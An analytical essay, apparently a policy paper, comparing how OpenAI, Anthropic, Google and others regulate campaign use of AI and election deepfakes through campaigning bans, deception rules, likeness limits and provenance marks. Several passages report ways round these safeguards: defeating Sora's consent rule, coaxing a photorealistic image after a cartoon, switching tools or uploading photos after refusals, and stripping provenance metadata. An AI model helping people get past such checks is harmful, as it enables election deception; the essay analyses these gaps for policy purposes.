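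Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy, a distinction he finds arbitrary. One difference is that drafting a policy does not put AI-generated persuasion in front of voters. But a script, which OpenAI permits, does so once the candidate reads it on television. OpenAI could argue that the candidate becomes answerable for the words by speaking them. That is true and is a reason to allow scripts, but a campaign that signs its name to a cartoon is answerable for it in much the same way.

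This objection is weaker against the bans on voter-level targeting and public chatbots. Those bans address a worry about volume and personalisation that no human staff could match, and a campaign can make an honest case without targeting individual voters or running a chatbot. A ban on a single signed image has no comparable justification.

Critics also argue that bans do the most harm to campaigns with little money. A well-funded Senate candidate who cannot generate a scene can pay actors to perform it, while a candidate for county commissioner goes without. The tools are cheap for everyone. The Republican National Committee, OpenAI's largest political customer in the filings the Post examined, had paid only about $9,700. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who now runs a consulting firm, told the Post that going without AI in material for voters "can be a huge disadvantage".

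Research on actual ads neither confirms nor refutes this objection. The $137 million spent on showing 220 ads averages roughly $620,000 per ad, and sponsors who can spend that much could have afforded a film crew. But that total largely leaves out free posts, which are what a poor campaign would mostly use an image generator for. The objection is probably right about video, where the saving is largest, and weaker for speeches and scripts, which OpenAI lets everyone generate. Evasion could widen the gap between rich and poor campaigns, because a rich campaign can hire consultants who know which tools will fulfill which requests, while a first-time candidate is more likely to accept a refusal.

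### Where refused campaigns go

The remaining objection is that a ban only sends campaigns elsewhere, either to a more permissive company or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without the developer's supervision. Two cases from 2024 support it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s chatbot came back on another provider's model after OpenAI suspended it. After OpenAI suspended Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips, the super PAC behind it planned to try again with an open-source alternative, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. But chatbots stop working when they lose their model, so their owners had to switch models or give up, while someone who wants a picture has easier options.

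A campaign can get pictures of public figures from mainstream tools without technical skill or an open-weight model. CJR reports that in the Tow Center's October 2025 test of fifteen public figures, Meta's generator blocked images of only one, Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest tools, but after an update that month it produced realistic images of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. These results show that such images are available, but not that any campaign has been refused by one tool and then gotten what it wanted from another.

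The 2026 ads provide almost no such proof, because hardly anyone outside the campaigns knows which tools made them. Gemini traced the crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad to Google's AI. Tuquero reports that it did the same for a picture Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, posted in June, which appeared to show a female version of Talarico. The Texas Tribune checked John Cornyn's "show dog" video with two detectors, which gave a 99 percent probability of AI but didn't identify the tool. The tool behind the six Citizens for Sanity ads is unknown.

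Two identifications are too few to support any claim about market share, and the sample is biased because both came from Google's own chatbot, which can recognise Google's output more easily than a competitor's. Even if the identifications are correct, the designers may have chosen Google because they liked its results, without trying ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that campaigns stay with a provider and ignore its ban. The Post found that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 parties and political action committees had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Most may have kept to permitted tasks, but two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising, apparently unaware of the rule or unconcerned about it. Wilson said that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, of which only scripts are clearly allowed.

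Campaigns can also leave AI-generated ads to super PACs, as they already do with much of their negative advertising, and consultants told the Post that they expected more candidates to do so. OpenAI's rule applies to super PACs too, but in practice this shifts the riskiest material to groups that are not on the ballot.

Better records would show how often campaigns switch AI tools. Colorado's requirement that a deepfake's metadata name the AI tool could help if campaigns comply. Providers could also publish how many requests they refuse from registered committees' accounts. Neither would reveal much about the use of open-weight models, which a consultant can run without an account or an invoice.

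Defenders of a ban can reply that a company is responsible for its own tools, and that "someone else will do it" would excuse almost anything. That reply is sound for a deceptive ad, but a rule against deception would also have refused that ad. The two policies differ most clearly on honest ads. When a ban pushes an honest ad to another tool, it prevents no deception and may leave the public with less information. OpenAI now puts provenance data in the images that ChatGPT makes. A campaign that uses an open-weight model to make its sinking-ship image instead may get a file without any.

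## Policies that bar deception instead

A deception rule lets campaigns use a model for advocacy but forbids them to mislead voters or hide who is speaking. A consultant can use the model to make a cartoon of a sinking ship with the opponent's name on the hull, or fifty versions of an honest leaflet. But the company has to decide much more often what counts as misleading.

### What Anthropic's rule covers

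Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, permits campaigning only by implication. It contains no ban on campaigning, and it says generally that it does not exclude any line of business. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) is clearer. It describes a test of 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request. A model that refused to write an honest stump speech would therefore do badly on this test.

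As of June 2026, Anthropic had no models that generate images, video or audio, according to Bernard. Its election clauses therefore mainly affect the work around synthetic media, such as writing scripts, coding connections between tools, and writing instructions for video generators. Those instructions matter more now that people use Claude as an agent, which carries out long tasks by operating other software. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through connected tools, so if a consultant has Claude produce a clip of an opponent with another company's generator, the clip must still comply with Anthropic's policy.

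The clause most relevant to deepfakes bars content that "falsely appears to come from" a real candidate or campaign, and it also protects officials, election authorities and news organisations. It fits the New Hampshire robocall exactly, because the call seemed to come from Biden, but it fits attack ads less well. The ads showing Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments came from a super PAC, and no viewer would have thought that Ossoff had released them. Anthropic probably also means the clause to cover a candidate's faked performance within an ad, since the clause lists fabricated statements among its examples. Even so, it doesn't easily cover a silent shot of a candidate in a beauty salon.

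Another of the examples is "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic", so a label can determine whether synthetic media is allowed. Anthropic does not specify how large the label must be, how long it must stay on screen, or whether metadata would be enough. It is also unclear whether a label would make a fabricated statement acceptable. Grammatically, the disclosure condition applies only to synthetic media. On that reading, a campaign may show a labelled synthetic senator but may not have him say anything he never said, so Mike Collins's video of Ossoff boasting that he had only seen a farm on Instagram would break the rule even with a label. On a looser reading, a label would make the video acceptable.

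A clone that a candidate has approved does come from that candidate, so a campaign can presumably use it without a label. But if the campaign uses the clone for automated calls to voters at scale, a separate clause forbids it from hiding that the calls are artificial.

Anthropic's broadest election clause bars "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. It applies regardless of intent, realism or harm, and makes no exception for labelled material. It covers a false polling date and, read literally, a leaflet that counts twelve procedural votes on one bill as twelve votes for higher taxes. Campaigns routinely make claims like the leaflet's. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend to stop them all, but customers can't tell from the wording which ones it would stop.

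Customers also may not misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion. This clause belongs to a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The clause also applies to a registered party that pays influencers for posts that look spontaneous. A nonprofit that signs its ads but lawfully keeps its donors secret is a harder case. Anthropic doesn't define "sponsor", but it probably means whoever is behind the message in the ordinary sense, because counting donors as sponsors would force it to turn away many American outside groups.

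Anthropic's policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" only in a clause about impersonation in its disinformation section. The election section does not repeat the exemption, though a sensible reviewer would extend it to election parody anyway. The disclosure requirement is odder, because some parody is obvious without a label. An unlabelled video of a Senate candidate as a vampire, for example, would probably be acceptable even without the exemption, because it would fool no one.

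Disclosure can also be lost when someone else reposts a file. Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of Christopher Kohls's Kamala Harris parody received over 129 million views, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. A provider that exempted disclosed parody could have helped Kohls without breaking its own policy, and a huge audience could still have seen the video without the label.

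### What changed from the 2025 version

The version of Anthropic's usage policy in force from September 2025 barred political content "designed to deceive or mislead voters" and named synthetic media of political figures as an example. This covered any deceptive picture of a candidate, including one in which the candidate says nothing, but Anthropic had to establish that the purpose was to deceive. The 2026 clause on content that falsely appears to come from a candidate doesn't depend on purpose. It is easier to apply but covers fewer kinds of picture, so Anthropic has to rely on the broad clause on misleading information for the rest.

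The 2025 text also barred advocacy material containing "demonstrably false claims about facts, data, or events". Anthropic has removed that line but kept its ban on false or misleading information. The removal hurts customers, because they could infer from "demonstrably" roughly how much proof Anthropic would need before it refused an ad.

The limit on voter targeting is also gone. The old clause, which Rijo quotes, barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". When Anthropic announced that ban in August 2025, it called the activity it wanted to stop "misleading or invasive". An honest letter to a voter is not misleading, so the objection to targeting was presumably that it is invasive.

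Other clauses in Anthropic's policy now limit some uses of personal data. Users may not access private information without permission, track someone's online activity or associations without consent, or use biometric data to infer political opinions. They also may not build profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their consent if the profiles serve another prohibited use. A campaign therefore seems to be within the rules if it gives Claude a lawfully obtained voter file and asks for an honest letter suited to each household. OpenAI prohibits this work because it counts as scaled campaign messaging, which is now one of the clearest differences between the two companies' policies.

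Anthropic can also now suspend a customer it only suspects of a violation, whereas under the 2025 text it had to learn of one, though Rijo points out that it added warnings and partial limits to the available penalties. With a clause as broad as "misleading information", this lower threshold gives a campaign little certainty in the last weeks before a vote.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention campaigning, so campaigns may use Google's tools on the same terms as everyone else. Google last modified the policy in December 2024, before almost all of the ads that made news in the 2026 cycle. The policy bars impersonating a person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so a customer breaks this clause only if they both fail to disclose the impersonation and intend to deceive. It also bars misleading claims about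 "governmental or democratic processes" that are meant to deceive. This covers false polling hours, but it is much less clear that a fake beauty treatment counts as a claim about a democratic process.

Elsewhere in the same document, Google bars content that facilitates "the insulting of others", regardless of intent. Taken literally, this rules out a large share of attack advertising, including John Cornyn's video of Wesley Hunt as a show dog. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, but it doesn't list satire or political speech. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalistic uses. A campaign could call its joke artistic, but it can't know in advance whether Google would agree.

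| Policy | Honest campaigning | Test for deception | What disclosure does | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed, except individual targeting and some mass vote solicitation | Content designed to mislead voters; false or misleading information | No stated effect on synthetic media | No exception in the election or misinformation sections |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | Content that falsely appears to come from a candidate; false or misleading information | Can make synthetic media acceptable | Exempt from the impersonation clause if clearly disclosed |
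| Google, December 2024 | Not mentioned | Intent to deceive | Explicit disclosure makes impersonation acceptable | Not named; might count as artistic |

Meta has published less about its models than about its platforms. Bernard found that its 2026 election statement covers labels on ads and action against covert influence campaigns but describes no safeguards for its chatbot or for Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", but Meta can do little to enforce this against someone who has downloaded the model.

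Microsoft courts campaigns with a page that lists training in generative AI and in Copilot, its AI assistant, alongside its election protection work. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* binds every customer of its AI services, including developers who build their own applications. It replaced separate codes for generative AI, face analysis and synthetic speech, so one set of terms applies to a vendor that uses all three in a campaign video. Microsoft also endorsed the 2024 Munich accord's definition of election deepfakes, which it described as "a concretely defined set of deepfake abuses". Bernard found no updated election statement from the company for 2026.

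xAI's rules now carry the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, promises to "maximize your control" and asks users to be law-abiding, responsible and "safe for humanity". None of those general aims would help a reviewer decide whether to put a grin on a senator's face. Two months before that version took effect, Bernard had found no clear election policy at xAI and cited a report that its chatbot, Grok, would readily endorse candidates.

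Some smaller companies have more specific policies. Bernard lists Mistral, Snap and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as having rules written for elections, and notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, bars all use for political campaigns.

### What "deceptive" can mean

All these policies depend on words such as "misleading", "deceive" or "disinformation", and the companies rarely explain what has to be false. Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024), a checklist of election risks, groups together examples that a reviewer would have to check in different ways: a fake celebrity endorsement, fake audio of a state's top election official plotting to change vote totals, and altered snippets of a real speech.

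Invented quotes are the easiest deception to check. If a script shows an official saying he plans to change the vote count, the reviewer can ask the campaign when he said it. If the campaign has no source, it invented the statement, and the reviewer can conclude this without judging the official or his party.

A campaign may have a source for a politician's words but no recording of them, and use synthetic media to fabricate one. In an early American example, from the 2024 Republican primary, a political action committee supporting Ron DeSantis ran an ad in Iowa in which a synthetic Donald Trump complained about Kim Reynolds, the state's governor. University of Virginia's *Is That Real?* explains that the words came from one of Trump's social media posts and only the voice was artificial. The voice added a tone that the post did not have, but because Trump had chosen to address the public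 in those words, the ad probably misled listeners less than a video that invents a politician's delight.

A video can give a false context even when everything on screen is genuine, as the Harris campaign's shortened clip of JD Vance did. A reviewer can catch such a cut only by finding the full remark and deciding what the speaker meant. This is easy for the Vance clip, because his next words reversed the point, but much harder for a composite such as Ken Paxton's mock Genesis.

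A message has a false origin when it comes from someone other than the apparent sender, even if its content is accurate. A letter from an invented nurse about a real hospital closure misleads readers about who is upset. The campaign always knows who the real sender is, though a model provider usually can't confirm it.

### The Schumer ad

The National Republican Senatorial Committee's video used AI-generated footage of Chuck Schumer speaking a real quote of his, with a small "AI GENERATED" label. It left out the rest of his remark. A provider asked to make this video would have to judge the fabricated footage and the selective quotation together.

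Anthropic would see a script and a description of the shot. The line is a real quotation and the video is labeled as synthetic, so the ad passes the clause on content that appears to come from an official, provided a faint label counts. It could still break the clause on misleading information, either because it omits half of the quotation or because it invents the speaker's glee. Anthropic could justify approving or refusing the ad under its own policy.

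Google would have to decide whether the ad's small, transparent lettering counts as "explicit disclosure". If it doesn't, Google would also have to find that the committee meant to deceive. The committee publicly defended the ad by saying the words were Schumer's own. Requiring intent favours the committee more than Anthropic's wording does, since a customer can nearly always offer an innocent purpose. OpenAI also bars deceptive synthetic media, but it might refuse the ad simply as campaign advocacy, depending on what "scaled" means.

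The Munich accord handles the Schumer ad better than any of the individual policies because its definition covers a faked appearance or voice as well as faked actions. Schumer's appearance and voice were fake regardless of where the words came from, so the only open question is whether the fake was deceptive. Google and Anthropic both signed the accord, but their current rules are less clear about such an ad.

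It is unclear whether Llama's policy bars the ad, because a true quotation is not obviously disinformation. SpaceXSI's stated aims require the ad to be lawful but do not otherwise settle whether it is allowed.

A more useful clause would bar footage that viewers are likely to mistake for a real recording. It would cover the Schumer ad unless the label were too prominent to miss. It would not cover the shortening of the quotation, which seems acceptable because a campaign could shorten it the same way in a leaflet, and Schumer's office can publish the full remark.

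### A labelled scene that never happened

Front Line Action's Michigan ad depicted Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game that celebrates 9/11. It carried written and spoken disclaimers, so it satisfies Anthropic's condition that synthetic media be disclosed. The scene might also qualify as "clearly disclosed" fiction, but that exemption applies only to the impersonation clause, not to the clause on misleading information about candidates. The ad's suggestion that El-Sayed would enjoy the game is, in a sense, information about a candidate, and to apply the second clause Anthropic would have to decide whether the suggestion is fair.

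Under Google's policy, the disclaimer takes the ad outside the impersonation clause, but the bans on insults and hatred still apply. A reviewer would have to decide whether the scene is too offensive, which is a judgement about taste and harm more than about deception. One company could therefore accept the ad and the other reject it, for reasons that have little to do with whether any viewer believed the game took place.

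A company could avoid these difficulties by refusing every invented scene that includes a real politician, but it would also block some legitimate advocacy. In *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, a law review article on disclosure rules, Paget (2024) observes that synthetic media can lower campaign costs and "more vividly illustrate conceptions of a political choice's consequences". The Republican National Committee's 2023 video illustrated such consequences by depicting an imagined second Biden term. Because the video showed a future, no viewer could mistake it for a recording of a past event, and voters could judge the forecast for themselves.

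This defence is weaker for the board game ad about El-Sayed, which illustrates an accusation against him rather than the results of a policy. But a usage policy could hardly separate the two. The super PAC could have turned the scene into a forecast by adding "Imagine the parties at Senator El-Sayed's house", without changing the images. A rule against deception can reasonably require an unmistakable label on both ads and leave the candidate to answer the smear, even though research on deepfakes suggests that viewers may think less of him anyway.

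### Whether companies become judges of political truth

The main objection to a deception rule is that it gives private companies the power to decide which political claims are true. Bernard says AI companies are already defending themselves against accusations from the right that their models are biased, and for now most of the ads they refused would be Republican. Anthropic's wording strengthens the objection because it also covers misleading information about "policies". Elections are supposed to settle questions like whether a health bill will close rural hospitals, and an employee who refuses an ad for getting the answer wrong has taken a side.

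Defenders of deception rules can reply that a reviewer can recognise fabricated footage without judging anyone's opinions. *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, drafted by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, shows how such a test might work. It covers "realistic but false" images, audio and video, and its standard is how the depiction appears to a reasonable person. Collins's video of Ossoff is an easy case under this test because it realistically showed a real senator saying words he had not said. Reviewers who disagreed about the shutdown, farmers and Ossoff himself should still reach the same conclusion.

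The reply is convincing for false words, false footage and false senders, though reviewers can still disagree about what a reasonable person would believe. The model law also requires an intent to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. A provider can rarely see that intent in a request, but it doesn't need to copy the requirement. It can also apply the test to flattering fakes, such as an invented crowd around the customer's own candidate, if it extends the test from people to events.

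The reply does not work for false context, where a reviewer has to interpret what a politician meant, and it does not justify a general ban on misleading claims about policy. A narrower rule would cover hidden sponsors, false instructions about how to vote, and realistic fabrications that viewers might take for recordings. It would leave disputed claims about records and policies to opponents and journalists. Some lies would get through and do harm, since experiments suggest that text deceives people about as often as video does. But a campaign can type a false sentence without help, so a company that declined to write it would prevent very little.

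Anthropic may seldom have to make such rulings. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations, at most about five in the sample, contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. This is weak evidence about campaigns, because the figure comes from Anthropic's own classification of conversations in its consumer app, and a campaign's vendor may well reach Claude through an application built on it. The figure also leaves out any borderline claims that Anthropic let pass because nobody wanted to rule on them.

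The argument about fabricated footage supports Anthropic's policy less than Google's or OpenAI's, because Claude mostly produces text. Anthropic can still check whether a script attributes an invented statement to a real person, or whether instructions for another tool are meant to produce a realistic fake. But it can judge the other claims in an attack script only by whether they are true, because there is no footage to examine. The standard it dropped in November, "demonstrably false", would suit those claims better than "misleading".

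## Rules on politicians' faces and voices

A likeness rule limits whose face, body or voice a tool will generate. Companies build these limits into their image, video and voice products, so a generator can refuse a request for a picture of a senator without the company making most of the judgements about truth that a deception rule requires. But the software can usually identify the senator and not the customer's purpose, so it may treat a smear, a fair joke and the senator's own advertisement alike.

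Rules on politicians' faces and voices take four forms. A company can refuse requests for named politicians, require the consent of the person shown, block the cloning of voices on a protected list, or allow pictures of public figures but make them look drawn instead of photographed.

### Refusing politicians by name

In January 2024 OpenAI announced that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. In practice, the system more often removed the person's name from the request than declined it. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them to three generators every week from August to November 2024. OpenAI's system blocked 17 percent of the requests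 and rewrote the others before generating images. One rewrite replaced Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, with "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, so a campaign that asked for a picture of its opponent would usually have received one of someone else.

Midjourney, another image generator, took a blunter approach and was blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump by mid-March 2024. Earlier that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, had found it the worst of the tools in a test of election disinformation, with failures in 65 percent of runs. Associated Press' *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump* describes a test request for the two men "shaking hands at the beach", which produced a warning and, on the second attempt, an abuse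 alert. David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, did not claim to have weighed the effect on satire. He told users, "I don't really care about political speech," according to Nover in *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

These refusals probably prevented some misuse. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked three generators for images to support 20 false stories, DALL·E produced 2, Midjourney 9 and xAI's Grok 16. Likeness rules may not explain all of that difference, since the companies had other safeguards too.

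OpenAI gave up its blanket refusal in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's new image generator would depict adult public figures, partly to allow satire and political speech, and that anyone who objected could opt out. According to the technology site BGR, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. The only people OpenAI still refuses to depict by name are those who ask to be on the opt-out list, which CJR found still in use in October 2025. Google loosened Gemini's limits on public figures that same month.

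### Requiring consent

OpenAI applied a much stricter rule to video. People could appear in other users' videos only if they had created a "cameo", a reusable likeness, in the Sora app and agreed to share it. In October 2025 OpenAI told CJR that the rules for the two products differed because "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness and deception. When it launched Sora 2, the model behind the app, OpenAI also restricted uploads of videos and of pictures showing realistic people, which made it harder to use a face from outside the app.

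For a time, ChatGPT's image generator could depict a politician who had neither opted out nor given consent, but Sora could not. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, got around Sora's consent rule within a day of Sora's release, using fairly sophisticated methods to produce deepfakes.

The more recent *Prohibited Use Policy* from the voice company ElevenLabs, last updated on 9 October 2026, links to a form for people who believe someone has already used their voice without consent. The form is useful against a clone that stays online for months, but much less useful against a robocall that goes out two days before a primary.

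### Protected voices

ElevenLabs, which made the tool behind the New Hampshire robocall, banned the account responsible in January 2024 and added a list of "no-go" voices in February. The list covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, GZERO reported. According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, the software detects and blocks attempts to clone listed voices. On its safety page, the company still promised to block clones of "celebrity and other high risk voices" as of 30 September 2026, when the page was captured by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

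ElevenLabs's written rules were once far broader than its list of voices. *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) prohibited customers from mimicking any political candidate or elected official, and from using the company's tools for any campaigning. Cloning the voice of a candidate for county sheriff would therefore have broken the rules, but software that looked only for listed voices would not have stopped it. The ban on campaigning may no longer apply, because ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 that ElevenLabs had narrowed its election clause to focus on disinformation.

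### Drawings instead of photographs

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now uses a cartoon style for images "depicting election interference or that may discourage voting". The aim is to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. A cartoon can still break OpenAI's rules if someone uses it to keep people from voting.

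The change covers only images that show election interference or give people a reason to stay at home, such as a picture of a poll worker destroying ballots or of soldiers outside a polling place. A picture of Senator Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon does neither, so the change does not cover it. Most of the campaign ads that caused arguments in 2026 would also fall outside it, though OpenAI's other rules might still bar them.

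ChatGPT's safeguard is inconsistent even within its narrow subject. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for a security-camera image of someone emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, then made it photorealistic when he asked. A CNET reporter who had earlier tried the same two steps with a picture of immigration agents at a polling place got a refusal. Gemini refused Pearl's request, but that does not make Google stricter overall. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and found real safety improvements at only one company, which Pearl identifies as OpenAI. He also quotes the Brennan Center's finding that Google and Meta had made convincing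 fakes easier to create.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI announced its new image generator, found that the tool produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that convincing political deepfakes violate the company's policies and reports a much lower rate, with only 0.35 percent of political prompts designed to produce forbidden images succeeding. The card's percentages imply that one of about 280 prompts succeeded.

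The results probably differ because the two tests counted different things, though the tests may have used different versions of the generator. OpenAI's automated grader checked for images that broke OpenAI's policy, while NewsGuard looked for images that conveyed a false claim. Both figures can be right if OpenAI treats many unflattering fabrications about candidates as acceptable commentary. Its safeguards may then work roughly as designed and still give a candidate little protection from an opponent's campaign.

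### A translated speech, an attack ad and a cartoon

Suppose a candidate for governor wants to release her stump speech in Spanish, in a clone of her voice. Her opponent's party wants a realistic picture of her asleep at her desk. A newspaper cartoonist wants to show her as a puppet of the electricity company. The table shows how each kind of rule treats these requests, if it works as intended.

| Rule | Her own voice in Spanish | The party's realistic picture | The cartoon |
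|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by name | No | No | No |
| Consent | Yes | Only if she agrees | Only if she agrees |
| Protected voices | No, if she is on the list | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| OpenAI's 2026 stylisation | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The translated speech is the easiest request to defend because the politician wrote the words and chose to publish them, and nobody else's reputation is at stake. But a rule that blocks her voice and gives her no way to prove that she is the one asking treats her like the consultant who cloned Biden's voice. ElevenLabs's description of its no-go voices mentions no exception for a politician who agrees. Andrew Cuomo would have had the same problem with pictures in 2024, when a generator that refused to depict any real person would have refused to show him washing windows in his own ad.

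A candidate's consent to the cloning of her voice helps only if the company can check it. A voice company could ask her to read a random sentence aloud and compare her reading with the recording she uploaded. It could then let her approve particular staff members, since candidates rarely operate the software themselves. Other rules might still restrict her. OpenAI bars campaign robocalls and mass audio messages, regardless of whose voice they use, and ElevenLabs requires government bodies at any level to get written approval before using its services. A governor's office would therefore need approval to translate her official announcements with ElevenLabs, but that requirement does not seem to apply to her re-election campaign.

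Consent cannot be the only test, because no candidate agrees to appear in an opponent's attack ad. A consent rule would bar a party from making any synthetic depiction of an opponent, however fair. It would have stopped the Republican Senate committee's synthetic version of James Talarico, which many people would welcome, but it would also stop an accurate reconstruction of a vote that an opponent missed. A party could still use real photographs or hire an actor, so the loss is smaller than it sounds, at least for a party with money.

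A cartoonist has no such substitute, because a caricature has to resemble its target. If the target can withhold consent, the people with the most power to abuse can decide who may mock them. OpenAI's opt-out list has a milder version of this fault, since it lets public figures block depictions in general, not just deceptive ones. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat fine art of public figures differently from photorealistic images. One user's request is weak evidence of how often artists are refused, but the distinction is sensible.

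Stylisation best suits the cartoonist, who wanted a drawing anyway. If OpenAI extended it to every picture of a politician made without consent, the party could still accuse the candidate of sleeping at her desk, but only with a drawing that nobody would mistake for photographic evidence. The drawing might still do much of the damage, since experiments have found that people think less of a politician after seeing a deepfake they do not believe. Stylisation would also weaken satire that depends on looking real, such as Gavin Newsom's pictures of Trump's officials crying in handcuffs.

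Stylisation is harder to apply to sound. A company could make an unauthorised voice clone sound robotic or squeaky, but a listener hearing it over a bad phone line might not notice.

### Which politicians get protection

Midjourney's 2024 block covered two men, the refusals OpenAI counted that year concerned five national politicians, and ElevenLabs built its list around contests for the highest office. Stability AI, which also makes image generators, protected some famous people much less than others. Greene and colleagues found that it blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the presidential election, then suddenly began blocking about 64 percent of their prompts without announcing a policy change. It blocked 96 percent of the prompts about people on the presidential tickets, but only 31.5 percent of those about the other politicians, including Biden, who was still president. The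 extra blocking ended two weeks after the election.

OpenAI's system, by contrast, blocked both groups at a rate of about 14 percent and removed nearly all the remaining names. Unequal protection is therefore avoidable, although the study included nobody less prominent than a senator or governor. Protection outside the United States was also doubtful. Before the 2024 European elections, Kayser-Bril reported in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers did not follow safeguards they had announced.

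Companies have practical reasons to protect the most prominent politicians first. A deepfake of a president can do harm nationwide, and a short list is easy to maintain. Even the partial list of US candidates that Gueorguieva and her colleagues used had almost 13,000 names. A voice company that wanted to protect them all would need a recording of each and would have to update the list after every primary. ElevenLabs says only that it is evaluating more voices.

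Candidates for lower office may need the protection more. Most voters know how Trump talks, and a fake of him will attract reporters within hours. Few people in a Texas House district could say whether a clone of Angelia Orr sounded like her, and perhaps no local newspaper would check. An opt-out list does not help much, because a school board candidate would have to know it exists and then sign up again with every other provider.

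Lesser-known politicians have a little unintended protection, because a model trained on few pictures of someone cannot draw that person well from a name alone. In the Tow Center's test, Grok and Meta's generator both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but CJR reports that neither produced an accurate likeness. A campaign can get around this by uploading a photograph of its opponent, if the tool accepts one.

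The upload is also a better place for the safeguard. A voice clone of a real person normally starts from a recording, and a realistic picture of a little-known candidate usually starts from a photograph. A company can ask whoever supplies the file to show that the person in it agrees, without knowing whether that person is a president or a candidate for local office. It could require this for realistic results but not for drawings, so the candidate could translate her speech and the cartoonist could draw his puppet. The rule would still block some legitimate work, such as Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, which relied on a clone of her voice. She is very unlikely to have given him permission.

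## Labels, watermarks and records of origin

A provider that can't tell whether a picture is a smear or a fair joke can still agree to make it under certain conditions. It can require that the campaign show viewers a disclaimer and that the finished advertisement appear in a public archive, where opponents and researchers can find it. It can also put provenance data in the file so that software can recognise the picture later. Google and Meta already have disclosure rules for the political ads they sell.

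### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

C2PA metadata is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. When ChatGPT generates an image, OpenAI's software attaches a record of which tool made it and when, and cryptographically signs the record together with a mathematical fingerprint of the image. Anyone can check the signature, which only OpenAI can produce. If someone alters the image or the record, the signature no longer matches. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to certify genuine footage.

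This method's weakness is that the record is separate from the picture, so deleting it doesn't change how the picture looks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and file format changes among the ordinary events that can remove or break the record.

SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it may well copy the watermark too. But a watermark holds much less information than a signed record.

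OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark and opened a web page where anyone can check whether an image came from its tools. It extended the watermark and the checks to audio in July.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible results for a check of an image's metadata: trusted, valid, invalid or not present. Under the C2PA standard, "valid" means that the signature is intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on a recognised list. The check reports a detection if the metadata is valid or trusted, OpenAI signed it, and it records that AI generated the image. For the watermark, the check reports only whether it found one and, sometimes, the model and the time.

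A positive result is strong evidence that the file came from an OpenAI tool, but it does not identify the account, prompt or purpose, or show whether the picture is misleading. OpenAI says a positive result covers content its tools generated or exported, so a real photograph that a campaign tidied up in ChatGPT would presumably also test positive. A politician could abuse this by running a genuine but damaging photograph through ChatGPT and citing the watermark in the copy as evidence that the photograph is fake, though anyone with the original could expose the trick.

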